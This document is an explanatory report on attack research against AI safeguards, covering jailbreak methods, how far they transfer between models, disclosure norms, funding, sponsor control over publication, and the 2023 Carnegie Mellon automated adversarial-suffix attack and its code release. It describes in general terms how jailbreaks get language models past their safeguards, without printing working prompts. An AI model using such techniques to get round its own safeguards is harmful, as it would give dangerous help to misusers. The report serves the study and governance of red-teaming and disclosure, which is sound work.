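# Attack Research on AI Safeguards: Who Funds It, Who Publishes It and by What Rules

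## What attack research on AI safeguards is and why its publication is disputed

Attack research on AI safeguards finds and describes ways in which the protections around a language model fail. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain laboratory procedures and search computer code for weaknesses, and some of these abilities would be about as useful to a criminal as to a student. The companies that make and run the models (developers) therefore fit them with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. University groups, government institutes, non-profit testers, hobbyists and the developers' own staff all try to break those safeguards, many of them to get the weaknesses fixed. They disagree about how much of a successful attack to publish, and when.

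### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers protect a model with several safeguards at once. They train it to decline dangerous requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as harmful. They also review past use for signs of misuse and restrict who may use the strongest models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single safeguard is a perfect defence and relies on the combination. Classifiers provide much of the protection. Anthropic reported that its first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks, the attempts to get round safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

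Harmful and harmless requests overlap, which makes them hard for a classifier to separate. Security teams scan code for flaws every day, but such a scan can also be the first step of a cyberattack, as Anthropic notes in its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The company set that model's classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin. To users, these blocks look like refusals of reasonable requests.

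A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested known jailbreaks on eight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a study for MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% without a jailbreak to about 19% with one, but the effect varied widely between models. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, and the consortium cannot yet tell whether they are robust, failed to understand the altered prompts, or benefited from grading errors.

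How much a jailbreak unlocks matters more than the fact that it works. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only the safety margin, meaning material the developer blocked out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses "universal" more loosely. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) applies the word to any jailbreak in which the same added text works across many requests, even in unrelated fields. "Universal" can therefore describe a technique that unlocks only help with cyberattacks or one that unlocks nearly everything.

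Universal jailbreaks worry researchers most because a serious crime usually takes many steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them. Anthropic's researchers warned, in a passage VentureBeat quoted, that universal jailbreaks could let non-experts carry out complex scientific work they otherwise couldn't. Severity ratings are open to argument, though. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to the end of June 2026 as minor, but it was judging its own product, and the industry has only a draft scale for grading severity.

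Anthropic suspected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. According to CNAS, jailbreaks persist because a model learns the line between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and always learns an approximation with gaps. If that is right, researchers will keep finding jailbreaks in every model, and the practical problem is what they should do with them.

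### How software security handles a flaw

People who find flaws in ordinary software argued over publication decades ago, and most of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from their compromise, coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker first, allows time for a fix and then publishes. CERT/CC, the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has brokered such disclosures since its foundation in 1988. In 2017 it published *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which describes the practice as gathering information from finders, coordinating who else receives it, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedies to those affected, including the public.

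A CERT/CC case begins with a private report of a software flaw. Staff check whether the report is correct and decide whether to take it on; they sometimes decline a valid one because the flaw is minor or time is short. If they accept it, they privately notify the company that makes the software and plan to publish after an embargo, an agreed period in which the company writes and tests a patch. If other firms have built the same code into their products, CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* calls for giving them the patch privately, if possible, before the public learns of the flaw. CERT/CC then publishes a note that credits the finder. If the company does not answer, CERT/CC sends a reminder and publishes the note even if it still gets no reply.

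The embargo normally lasts 45 days. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, publication then follows, with exceptions, whether or not a patch exists. The period is shorter if there is evidence that attackers already use the flaw, and longer if the flaw requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC defends the deadline partly on the grounds that finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have no choice but to publish alone and force the company to act. A deadline gives them a reason to wait while also pressing the company to hurry.

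All this assumes that a patch removes most of the danger of publication, that the company can reproduce the flaw, and that someone can work out whose products contain it. Each assumption is less reliable for jailbreaks.

### Where a jailbreak departs from a software bug

Probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a cautious researcher who finds a flaw may not report it unless the developer offers a safe harbour. This is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

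If the finder does report the flaw, the developer has to confirm it. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that worked once may fail on the next try. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in five of ten attempts, although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80%. Automated graders can also give different verdicts on the same answer. When the researchers required a grader to call an answer harmful ten times in a row instead of once, measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. Randomness in the grader's verdicts caused the entire drop, which disappeared when they switched that randomness off.

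The choice of grading rule can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeated harmful requests without altering them. The success rate was 100% under a check for refusal phrases alone, and 50% when a language model assessed the answers themselves. A claim that a jailbreak works therefore means little without the number of attempts and the grading rule. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel want reports to state how often the bad output appears.

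Researchers who find a jailbreak must also decide which companies to tell, because a jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that this depends on how strong the jailbreak is and how similar the two models' internal workings are. A responsible finder ought to warn several rival companies, yet Longpre and Appel observe that many tell only one. Telling more companies also means that more people know the method before a fix exists, and if one company repairs its model and publishes early, it exposes the slower ones. Software researchers face a similar problem, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has an entry for flaws that affect several vendors with incompatible policies. However, it is often easier to identify the affected products in software,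 because engineers can trace shared code to the products that contain it, whereas a jailbreak has to be tried on each model.

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting particular lines of code, but a jailbreak has no such lines behind it. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told people who might report flaws that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted by TechTarget). When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting safety problems that meet set criteria, it still excluded jailbreaks and reserved them for occasional private campaigns. Other companies reason similarly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found 11 mentions of jailbreaks, only 3 of which treated them as eligible for a report.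 In explaining why they reject some AI reports, Meta cited problems that cannot be reproduced consistently, and Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible.

A developer can respond to an attack by retraining the model or training a new classifier, but either may block harmless requests along with harmful ones. The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused far too much. An updated version added only 0.38% to the refusal rate and required some extra computing, but the evidence for its robustness came from synthetic tests. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging work. Developers can later reduce such false alarms, as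 Anthropic did when it adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to flag many fewer harmless questions.

A jailbreak is in one respect easier to fix than a software bug. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, one change updates it for every user, so nobody is left running an unpatched copy. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's position that fixes demand long-term effort, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both test safeguards, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that does so for developers, so they have a stake in developers taking reports seriously. The Fable 5 repair took under three weeks, which supports their view that fixes can be quick. It is weaker evidence that a fix can block a whole class of jailbreaks, since the 99% refers to one reported technique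 and not to its variants.

None of this helps with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The maker can release a safer successor but cannot recall or fix the copies already in circulation, so an embargo has no natural end. All eight models in the MLCommons test were open-weight. Maple and colleagues treated every release decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than the typical harm. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had already argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure procedure.

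### The dispute over publication

The first argument for publishing attacks is that it lets others check the findings. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defenders can often tell whether ordinary software has a flaw without exploiting it, but that this seems less true of machine learning. It therefore recommends that disclosures include working demonstrations. Readers also need a study's artefacts (its code, prompts, model outputs and datasets) to discover that a headline figure of 100% would become 50% under a different grading rule. The second argument is that published attacks give other developers, and academics with no access to a company's internal reports, something to build and test defences against.

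Publication also puts pressure on developers. Barton-Cooper recounts that in October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one finder's account of one company, but a deadline like CERT/CC's would have put some pressure on the developer to act, and none applied. Developers that invite reports often require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder to reveal the finding, in some cases even after the developer has fixed the flaw.

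But publishing a method gives it to people who could not have found it themselves. Finding a strong jailbreak takes skill and patience, which gives some protection, and releasing a reusable prompt or working program removes it. Maple and colleagues want publishers to ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who complain about secrecy, agree that it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before it is fixed.

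Publishing test materials can also make the tests they are meant to let others check less reliable. If a benchmark's prompts are public, a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those prompts, so that it scores well without becoming any harder to attack.

Both sides compare attack research on AI to software security research, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. Anthropic explains why Fable 5 may help people look for software bugs by citing the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Software owners can patch the bugs that people find. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks only to the extent that developers can fix them, and they can hardly do so in open-weight models.

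Most of the disagreement is about particular artefacts, since few people in the field argue for publishing everything or nothing. MLCommons published each model's overall grade, the scoring rubric and the grader's error rates. It withheld the prompts, the code, the identity of the attacks and each model's results on individual hazards. Only authorised reviewers can see the full evidence, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, as long as researchers may describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a deadline has passed. How much a general description helps attackers and how much it helps defenders are empirical questions.

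Cases differ in who paid for the work, how much notice the developer got before others learned of the method, what the researchers released, and what the developer did with the notice. A developer that funds an attack on its own model can also write the contract that governs publication. An hour's notice is only a courtesy, while a few months may be enough to train and test a new classifier. Releases range from a statement that a jailbreak exists to code that anyone can run.

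## Who pays for attack research

Nobody publishes the total spent on attacking AI safeguards. Foundations report what they spend on AI safety as a whole, developers do not report the cost of their own testing teams separately, and the prices of private testing contracts are rarely public. The closest estimate is in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, whose compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses. The funders it lists gave away more than $500 million in 2025, though some money was counted twice because it passed from one funder to another. That sum also covers policy work, training courses and research unrelated to jailbreaks, and the share that goes to attack research is unknown.

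Individual programmes are better documented, and they give a rough idea of what an attack researcher can earn, from whom and on what terms.

### Foundations and governments

The biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin uses the funder's public list of grants to estimate $400 million for 2025, so even the best-documented total depends on what is counted.

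Much of the new money goes to research on the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own, whereas attack research is mostly about misuse by people. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The funder has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against the people who run them. This research overlaps with attack research, but the billion-dollar total may include little money for people who study jailbreaks.

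Open Philanthropy's earlier request for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, shows more directly what the funder wanted. It set aside roughly $40 million over five months in 2025 for 21 research areas. One cluster, adversarial machine learning, paired a team that tries to make a model follow its rules with a team that looks for cases where it breaks them. Jailbreaks were among the topics the funder was keenest to support, particularly inputs that lead an AI agent to competently pursue something its developers clearly tried to prevent. It especially wanted inputs that might turn up in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. A proposal to get past a chemical weapons classifier would probably have fitted less well. Funders shape attack research in this way by choosing which failures are worth looking for.

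The application terms set no condition on publication and cover the cost of querying commercial models. Open Philanthropy expected to decide some requests for query funding faster than others. This funding makes researchers more independent because they don't have to ask the developer for free credits, though the developer can still close their account.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is smaller in this field and leans towards universities. According to the bulletin, it made 27 safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, and the bulletin's guess for 2026 is twice that amount. Its current call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, invites technical work on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems, which is broad enough to include attacks. Foresight Institute's smaller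 *Secure AI Grant* gives out $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year and accepts applications from companies if they can explain why they need a grant. An organisation with a track record can draw on several of these funders at once, as FAR.AI did in 2025 when it secured commitments of more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The UK government put £5 million into a Challenge Fund run by its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The fund's remit includes attempts to bypass safeguards. At the grant sizes given in a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, the money would fund between 25 and 100 projects. Attack research competes for these grants with work on failures in finance, healthcare and energy.

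The institute's other programme, the Alignment Project, is several times larger. It pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, so attacks on safeguards are at most a small part of its work. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund's roughly £27 million, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. A researcher with a government grant may therefore be spending a developer's money, although that money passes through a public body.

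### What developers pay for

Developers also fund outsiders directly, through grants, contests, testing contracts and free use of their models. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners. The fund has had a little over $10 million, about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend in five months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Going by the project titles, two of the 11 projects are clearly about attacks. FAR.AI will measure a gap between safety and adversaries in language models, and the British company Faculty AI will automate red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) for biological risks. Most of the other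 recipients are building benchmarks or monitors, or studying what AI agents can do.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has run the fund itself since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The companies' own association now manages money for research on their products. The Forum's announcement gives no terms on publication, so it is hard to say whether the change matters to grantees.

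For its first AI security contest, described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), Amazon picked ten university teams, paid five to build automated attackers and five to build safe coding assistants, and set them against each other in tournaments. Amazon spent more than $5 million on the contest, according to CTU (2025), the Czech Technical University in Prague, which entered a team. That included $2.5 million in grants to the universities and $700,000 in prizes. The rest presumably went on computing credits and running the event.

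The 2026 contest again had ten teams, including Carnegie Mellon, Purdue and Johns Hopkins, as listed in the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. Its subject has moved towards ordinary software security. Under Amazon's rules, the attacking teams look for security holes in web applications that the coding assistants have written. The defending teams' work is closer to jailbreaking, since each also builds a simulated malicious user and tries it on rivals' assistants.

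Testing contracts give outsiders access that a foundation cannot buy for them. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test the company's next models before release. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access selected organisations had to GPT-5. Those working on cyberattacks and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI offers all these assessors direct payment, free use of its models or both. It gives no amounts but says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it.

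### A market in jailbreaks

Some businesses buy flaws in other companies' models from the people who find them. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs one called 0DIN. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists 12 OpenAI products, so someone whose jailbreak falls outside OpenAI's public bounty can still offer it to 0DIN. For Claude models, 0DIN does not accept jailbreaks that yield only information about illegal drugs.

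To sell a flaw to 0DIN, the finder first sends a summary. Within three business days, 0DIN replies whether the flaw is in scope and what it might be worth, and the finder then decides whether to hand over the details. The finder must keep the flaw secret while 0DIN checks them, which normally takes two weeks, and, if they sign a contract, until 0DIN publishes. After signing, 0DIN tries to reach the developer with an overview, and the developer may ask for the full report.

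0DIN sets no fixed deadline like CERT/CC's for publishing flaws in a model itself. It publishes a flaw once it decides, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, so a jailbreak that nobody fixes could stay unpublished indefinitely. It sets a timetable only for flaws in applications built on models, where a company that responds gets up to 120 days.

Paying customers don't have to wait that long. In *AI Bug Bounty*, 0DIN promises that every validated submission becomes a probe (a ready-made test attack), a finding for a customer or a signal for evaluating models. The company sells a subscription feed and says that only the paid plans include full prompts and responses. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the top edition includes nearly 500 probes that 0DIN has not yet made public. Mozilla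 has also released a free scanner with 179 community probes and six from the bounty programme.

There is a reasonable case for selling early notice of attacks. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model cannot repair the model, but it can test its own product and add filters, and to do that it needs to know about an attack while it still works. The risk depends on who else subscribes, and 0DIN describes login checks and rate limits but no vetting of customers. 0DIN also has a commercial reason to delay publication, because subscribers pay partly for advance notice, which publication ends. This incentive is not evidence that 0DIN has ever held anything back, but it gives 0DIN, as the buyer of the attacks, a conflict of interest that a rule aimed only at developers would not cover.

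### Grants, salaries, contracts and bounties compared

The sums for a single award differ by a factor of thousands.

| Source of the money | One award | Usual recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | Researchers, new academic labs, non-profits |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | Individual researchers, teams, institutions |
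| Foresight Institute | Typically $10,000 to over $300,000 | Individuals, non-profits, some companies |
| Challenge Fund, from Contracts Finder | £50,000 to £200,000 | AI experts worldwide |
| AI Safety Fund, from Frontier Model Forum | Over $450,000 on average | Non-profits, universities, companies |
| Nova AI Challenge, from Amazon | $250,000 plus computing credits | University teams |
| Testing contract with OpenAI | Not public | Specialist testing organisations |
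| Bounty from 0DIN | $500 to $15,000 | Individual finders |

Amazon intends its $250,000 grant to support two full-time students for the length of the contest, about eight months, and to cover one month of a professor's pay. The university may take up to 35% for administration, which leaves at least $162,500 for the work. 0DIN's payments for a jailbreak start at $500 to $1,000. At $1,000 each, a team would have to sell more than 160 jailbreaks to raise $162,500. At $5,000 each, the most that 0DIN generally pays for a high-severity flaw, it would have to sell 33.

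Bounties therefore cannot sustain a research programme. They suit people who already have a method or who look for jailbreaks in their spare time, and the finder bears the risk that someone else will report the flaw first. For minor flaws, 0DIN pays the second person to report the same flaw half the price and the third a fifth, and gives later finders only credit. For more serious flaws, it splits the money among finders who report within a week of each other. The flaw must also be unpublished. These rules reward speed and secrecy, and give finders little reason to spend a month working out why an attack succeeds or which other attacks resemble it.

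A grant commits the funder before anyone knows what the researchers will find, and academics usually produce a paper with the money. Amazon requires every team it funds to submit an article detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Under a contract, researchers report privately to the developer about a particular model, often before its release, and the public may see only a summary in the document published with the model. The private report is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model next month, while a paper is more useful to the developer's competitors and to anyone who wants to build a better defence.

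### Whether developers' money shapes what researchers publish

An attack paper can embarrass the company whose model it breaks, and some researchers who write these papers depend on that company for money, credits or access. Few contracts are public, but Amazon's rules and OpenAI's contract excerpts show how much control these two developers have reserved for themselves.

Amazon publishes the required articles itself. To publish any other paper, a team must get Amazon's written approval, submit the text at least two weeks before the deadline, and make any changes Amazon requests to protect "confidential or other sensitive information". Amazon owns all model outputs from the contest, and teams may not publish them or release their systems without its approval. It can pay the grant in instalments and disqualify a team that breaks the rules. A team must disclose any other funders and may not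 accept money on terms that conflict with Amazon's, so a foundation that required open release of code probably could not share the cost.

These powers are strong, but suppression is less likely than they suggest. The teams have to publish something replicable, which is more than many research contracts require. The attackers also mostly break assistants and applications from other universities, so a successful attack doesn't embarrass Amazon much. The rule on outputs seems more serious, because readers sometimes need the actual answers to check a claimed success rate, and they can see them only if the sponsor agrees.

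OpenAI's excerpts come from agreements about assessments before a model's release. Under one of them, the assessor may publish for research purposes if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the assessor's own work product. Under a looser excerpt, researchers may publish non-commercial results from the publicly available version of a model without approval, and most other information stops being confidential after two years. Under terms like these, the developer's control over publication of a jailbreak can depend on whether the tester found it before or after launch. OpenAI lists red-teaming separately from these assessments, so its contracts for attacks on safeguards may differ.

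OpenAI says its review checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites reports that three AI testing organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, published after such a review. Those reports show that the approval rule allows some publication, but not what it stops, because a paper that OpenAI refused would not be on the list. Finding out would require a count of the papers that developers have blocked or altered, which neither Amazon nor OpenAI provides. Even that count would leave out testers who soften their conclusions in the hope of being invited back. OpenAI promises that payment for a job does not depend on the results, but it remains free to choose whom it hires for the next one.

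Developers probably have more control over outside researchers through access than through money. Some assessors refuse OpenAI's fee, but assessors sign the non-disclosure agreement whether or not they take it. A foundation can pay a testing group's salaries and its bills for using the public model, but the group still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased one. A researcher who wants to publish freely is better off attacking a public model, although the public will already have been exposed to any flaw the researcher finds.

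Proposals for reform have focused on funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support is too small and unpredictable to sustain outside testing, and that the leading companies should pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to start it. A common fund would free a small testing group from dependence on any one customer, but the group would still depend on the industry as a whole, and more so if the Forum ran the fund, as it now runs the AI Safety Fund. The design would work better with an outside manager like the one the AI Safety Fund lost in 2025.

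Disclosure is cheaper and could start immediately. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form on which evaluators report their conflicts of interest, how the developer selected and paid them, and what access they had. For attack research, the form would also need a line for who had the right to approve the text. Some testers would need permission to fill in that line, because the confidentiality terms in the OpenAI excerpt also cover the terms of the agreement.

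## Universities: the 2023 Carnegie Mellon attack and the open release of code

University researchers who attack a public chatbot usually have no contract with its developer, so they decide for themselves what to publish and when. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, described an automated way to find strings of characters that made open-weight models comply when added to a harmful request. The strings often also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers gave the companies a few days' notice and put their code online for anyone to use.

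### The release of July 2023

Three of the authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and one at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The project's web page lists two more, both from Google DeepMind. The university and the press named only the first four when the paper came out, so the other two probably joined for the revised version that Zou (2023) posted five months later, in December. If so, the revision added co-authors from one of the companies that the paper targeted.

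*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) acknowledges support from four American public bodies: DARPA (the military research agency), the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation. The Center for AI Safety supplied computing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not listed, so none of them could veto the paper as a sponsor, as Amazon can with papers from its contest teams.

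Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers told the three companies about their methods "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so the companies had about three days' notice, compared with the 45 days CERT/CC normally allows for a software flaw. OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers and said the company was constantly working on robustness. Anthropic's interim head of policy said it was looking for ways to thwart such attacks and had more to do. Google's spokesman said Bard already had important guardrails, which the company would keep improving. In the remarks Metz quotes, no one objects to the short notice or gives a date for a fix.

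Three days was not enough time for the companies to block every string that the group had made public. On the day of publication, Willison (2023) reported in *27th July 2023*, an entry on his software blog, that he had tried one of them on ChatGPT and it had worked. Knight (2023) reported in *Wired* that by August all three companies had blocked the examples in the paper, but none had a general defence. Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, sent Knight new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the group had thousands.

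A longer embargo would have solved only part of this. With 45 days, the companies could have blocked the strings before they were published, and perhaps trained filters on a larger sample. But nobody knew how to stop the method that generated them, and image-recognition researchers had worked on a similar problem for about a decade without solving it. Code released after the embargo would probably still have produced strings that worked.

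The group's disclosure statement covers only the companies that host closed models and mentions no notice to Meta. Yet the researchers had successfully attacked Meta's open-weight chatbot before they thought of trying ChatGPT, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. Meta could not have repaired copies already downloaded, but it might have used a warning when training its next model. The downloaded copies also mattered beyond Meta because, as co-author Matt Fredrikson pointed out, attackers can study small open models to learn how to attack large closed ones. A company can therefore keep its own model secret and still be exposed by a competitor's release.

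### What the researchers released, and why

Zou and colleagues wrote that it was proper to disclose the research "in full". They published the method, the code and the harmful requests they had used as tests. Their web page showed real answers from ChatGPT, which they had picked because the content was too vague to do much harm. However, Metz reports that they held back some of the strings to prevent widespread misuse. Anyone able to run the code could produce new strings, so this hindered only people who can do no more than copy and paste. They are probably a large share of those who try jailbreaks.

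An undated count by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, found that about 3,800 users had bookmarked the code's repository and 519 had made their own copies. With that many copies, the authors could no longer withdraw the code. The count does not distinguish students from defenders or criminals.

The researchers defended releasing everything on the grounds that the techniques were simple, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would have found them. They said that hand-made jailbreaks were already widespread online, so one more method would add little harm "for the time being". They also hoped to make the danger clear before companies handed more decisions to language models.

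The paper's claim about earlier literature is weaker than it sounds. Its conclusion reports that most existing attacks had failed against modern models and that this one substantially advanced the state of the art. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called it "a game changer". The claim and these assessments can both be right, because the individual techniques were public but the working combination was new. However, a person who wants to misuse a chatbot needs the combination. A dedicated team would have found the method, but such a team had the least to gain from the released code.

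The argument that the additional harm was small was much better, at least in 2023. Fredrikson said that the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable answers might not be especially severe, and that he worried more about future systems acting without supervision. A model that could write an offensive paragraph or repeat instructions from the internet gave an attacker little that a search engine did not. That argument depends on what the model can do, so it has to be reassessed for each generation. It would be hard to defend today for a method that got models to help find software vulnerabilities.

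The code could also be used for defence. The paper suggests that a developer repeatedly attack its own model and train it to give the right answer to each request that got through. This requires a working attack, and an academic with no research contract needs a public one. Fredrikson said that learning how to mount such attacks is often the first step towards a strong defence. The paper leaves open whether the training would work and whether it would make the model less useful.

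### From the university to the companies

The paper did no lasting harm to its authors' standing with the companies it embarrassed. In August 2024 OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and listed the 2023 work on bypassing safeguards among his achievements (OpenAI, 2024). He now chairs the committee, which, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

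Fredrikson and Kolter also founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them. Link (2026) reports in the company's own announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, that Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. Eleven recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, cite Gray Swan's work.

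Other researchers can reasonably conclude that openly publishing an attack is good for a career, though nothing suggests that the authors planned this, and most people who publish a jailbreak will not get a board seat. This gives researchers an incentive to publish whether or not publication helps defenders. The incentive reverses once developers become their customers, because a security company will soon lose clients who first learn of an attack from the *New York Times*. Gray Swan runs public contests that have produced over a million recorded attacks, which it uses to train its own products.

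Kolter's two roles also overlap, because he is chief scientist of Gray Swan, a company that OpenAI uses, and chairs the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety. OpenAI disclosed his Gray Swan post when it appointed him, but its announcement included no arrangement for recusal.

### How other academics behave

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, all from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing. They searched the archive for "security" together with terms for common kinds of attack, such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", and kept the papers whose titles or abstracts were clearly relevant. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024.

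They then classified each paper by hand. To find out whether its authors had warned anyone, they read the sections where such a statement would normally appear, including footnotes, and searched the rest for words like "disclose", "contact" and "company". If they found nothing, they recorded a no. To check for released code, they looked for a link and followed it. They classed dead links and repositories that held only a description as empty.

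None of the 80 papers declared a coordinated disclosure, and 41 contained no discussion of ethics. Thirty-six percent were functionally closed-source, meaning readers could not get working code from them.

Lent and colleagues left out preprints, which are posted online without peer review, and cite the Carnegie Mellon paper as an example of what they excluded. By their standards, it would have done better on disclosure than all 80 papers in their sample, because it at least states that the companies were warned. Like most of those papers, it released its code. The companies got three days' notice, which is less than CERT/CC gives but better than is usual in the field.

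The count of zero somewhat exaggerates the neglect of disclosure. Many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, which left no one to warn, or old ones such as BERT, which Google released years ago and which is no longer state of the art. Some authors may also have written to a company without mentioning it in the paper, and the coding would have missed that. The search terms did not include "jailbreak", and the sample includes papers that only propose defences, so the survey describes the surrounding field better than it describes attack research on safeguards. But some of the papers attacked commercial models, including OpenAI's, and those papers did not mention disclosure either.

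Lent and colleagues offer a practical explanation as well as the cultural one. Reviewers in language research like to see an experiment repeated on many models, which a computer can do overnight. But someone has to write to each developer, explain the problem and wait for an answer, so every added model means more work. They still recommend giving 60 to 90 days' notice where disclosure is possible, and trying to alert the maker or the hosting platform when the model is open-weight.

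### Whether missing code is a fault

Lent and colleagues count missing code against a paper, using an argument from software security. Criminals have the time and motive to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are busy with other work and may never do so. If the paper comes without code, attackers rebuild the attack first, and defenders have no code to test their own systems with. Keeping a weakness secret also gives a false sense of security, because such secrets tend to leak.

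They support this with the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure, which they take to mean that defenders are slow and need help. But the finding could also support the opposite conclusion. If attackers move within a day when they have to write the code themselves, giving it to them will not slow them down, and it will enable attacks by people who could not have written it. Defenders benefit from having the code early only if they can act on it, for example by installing a patch or training a filter.

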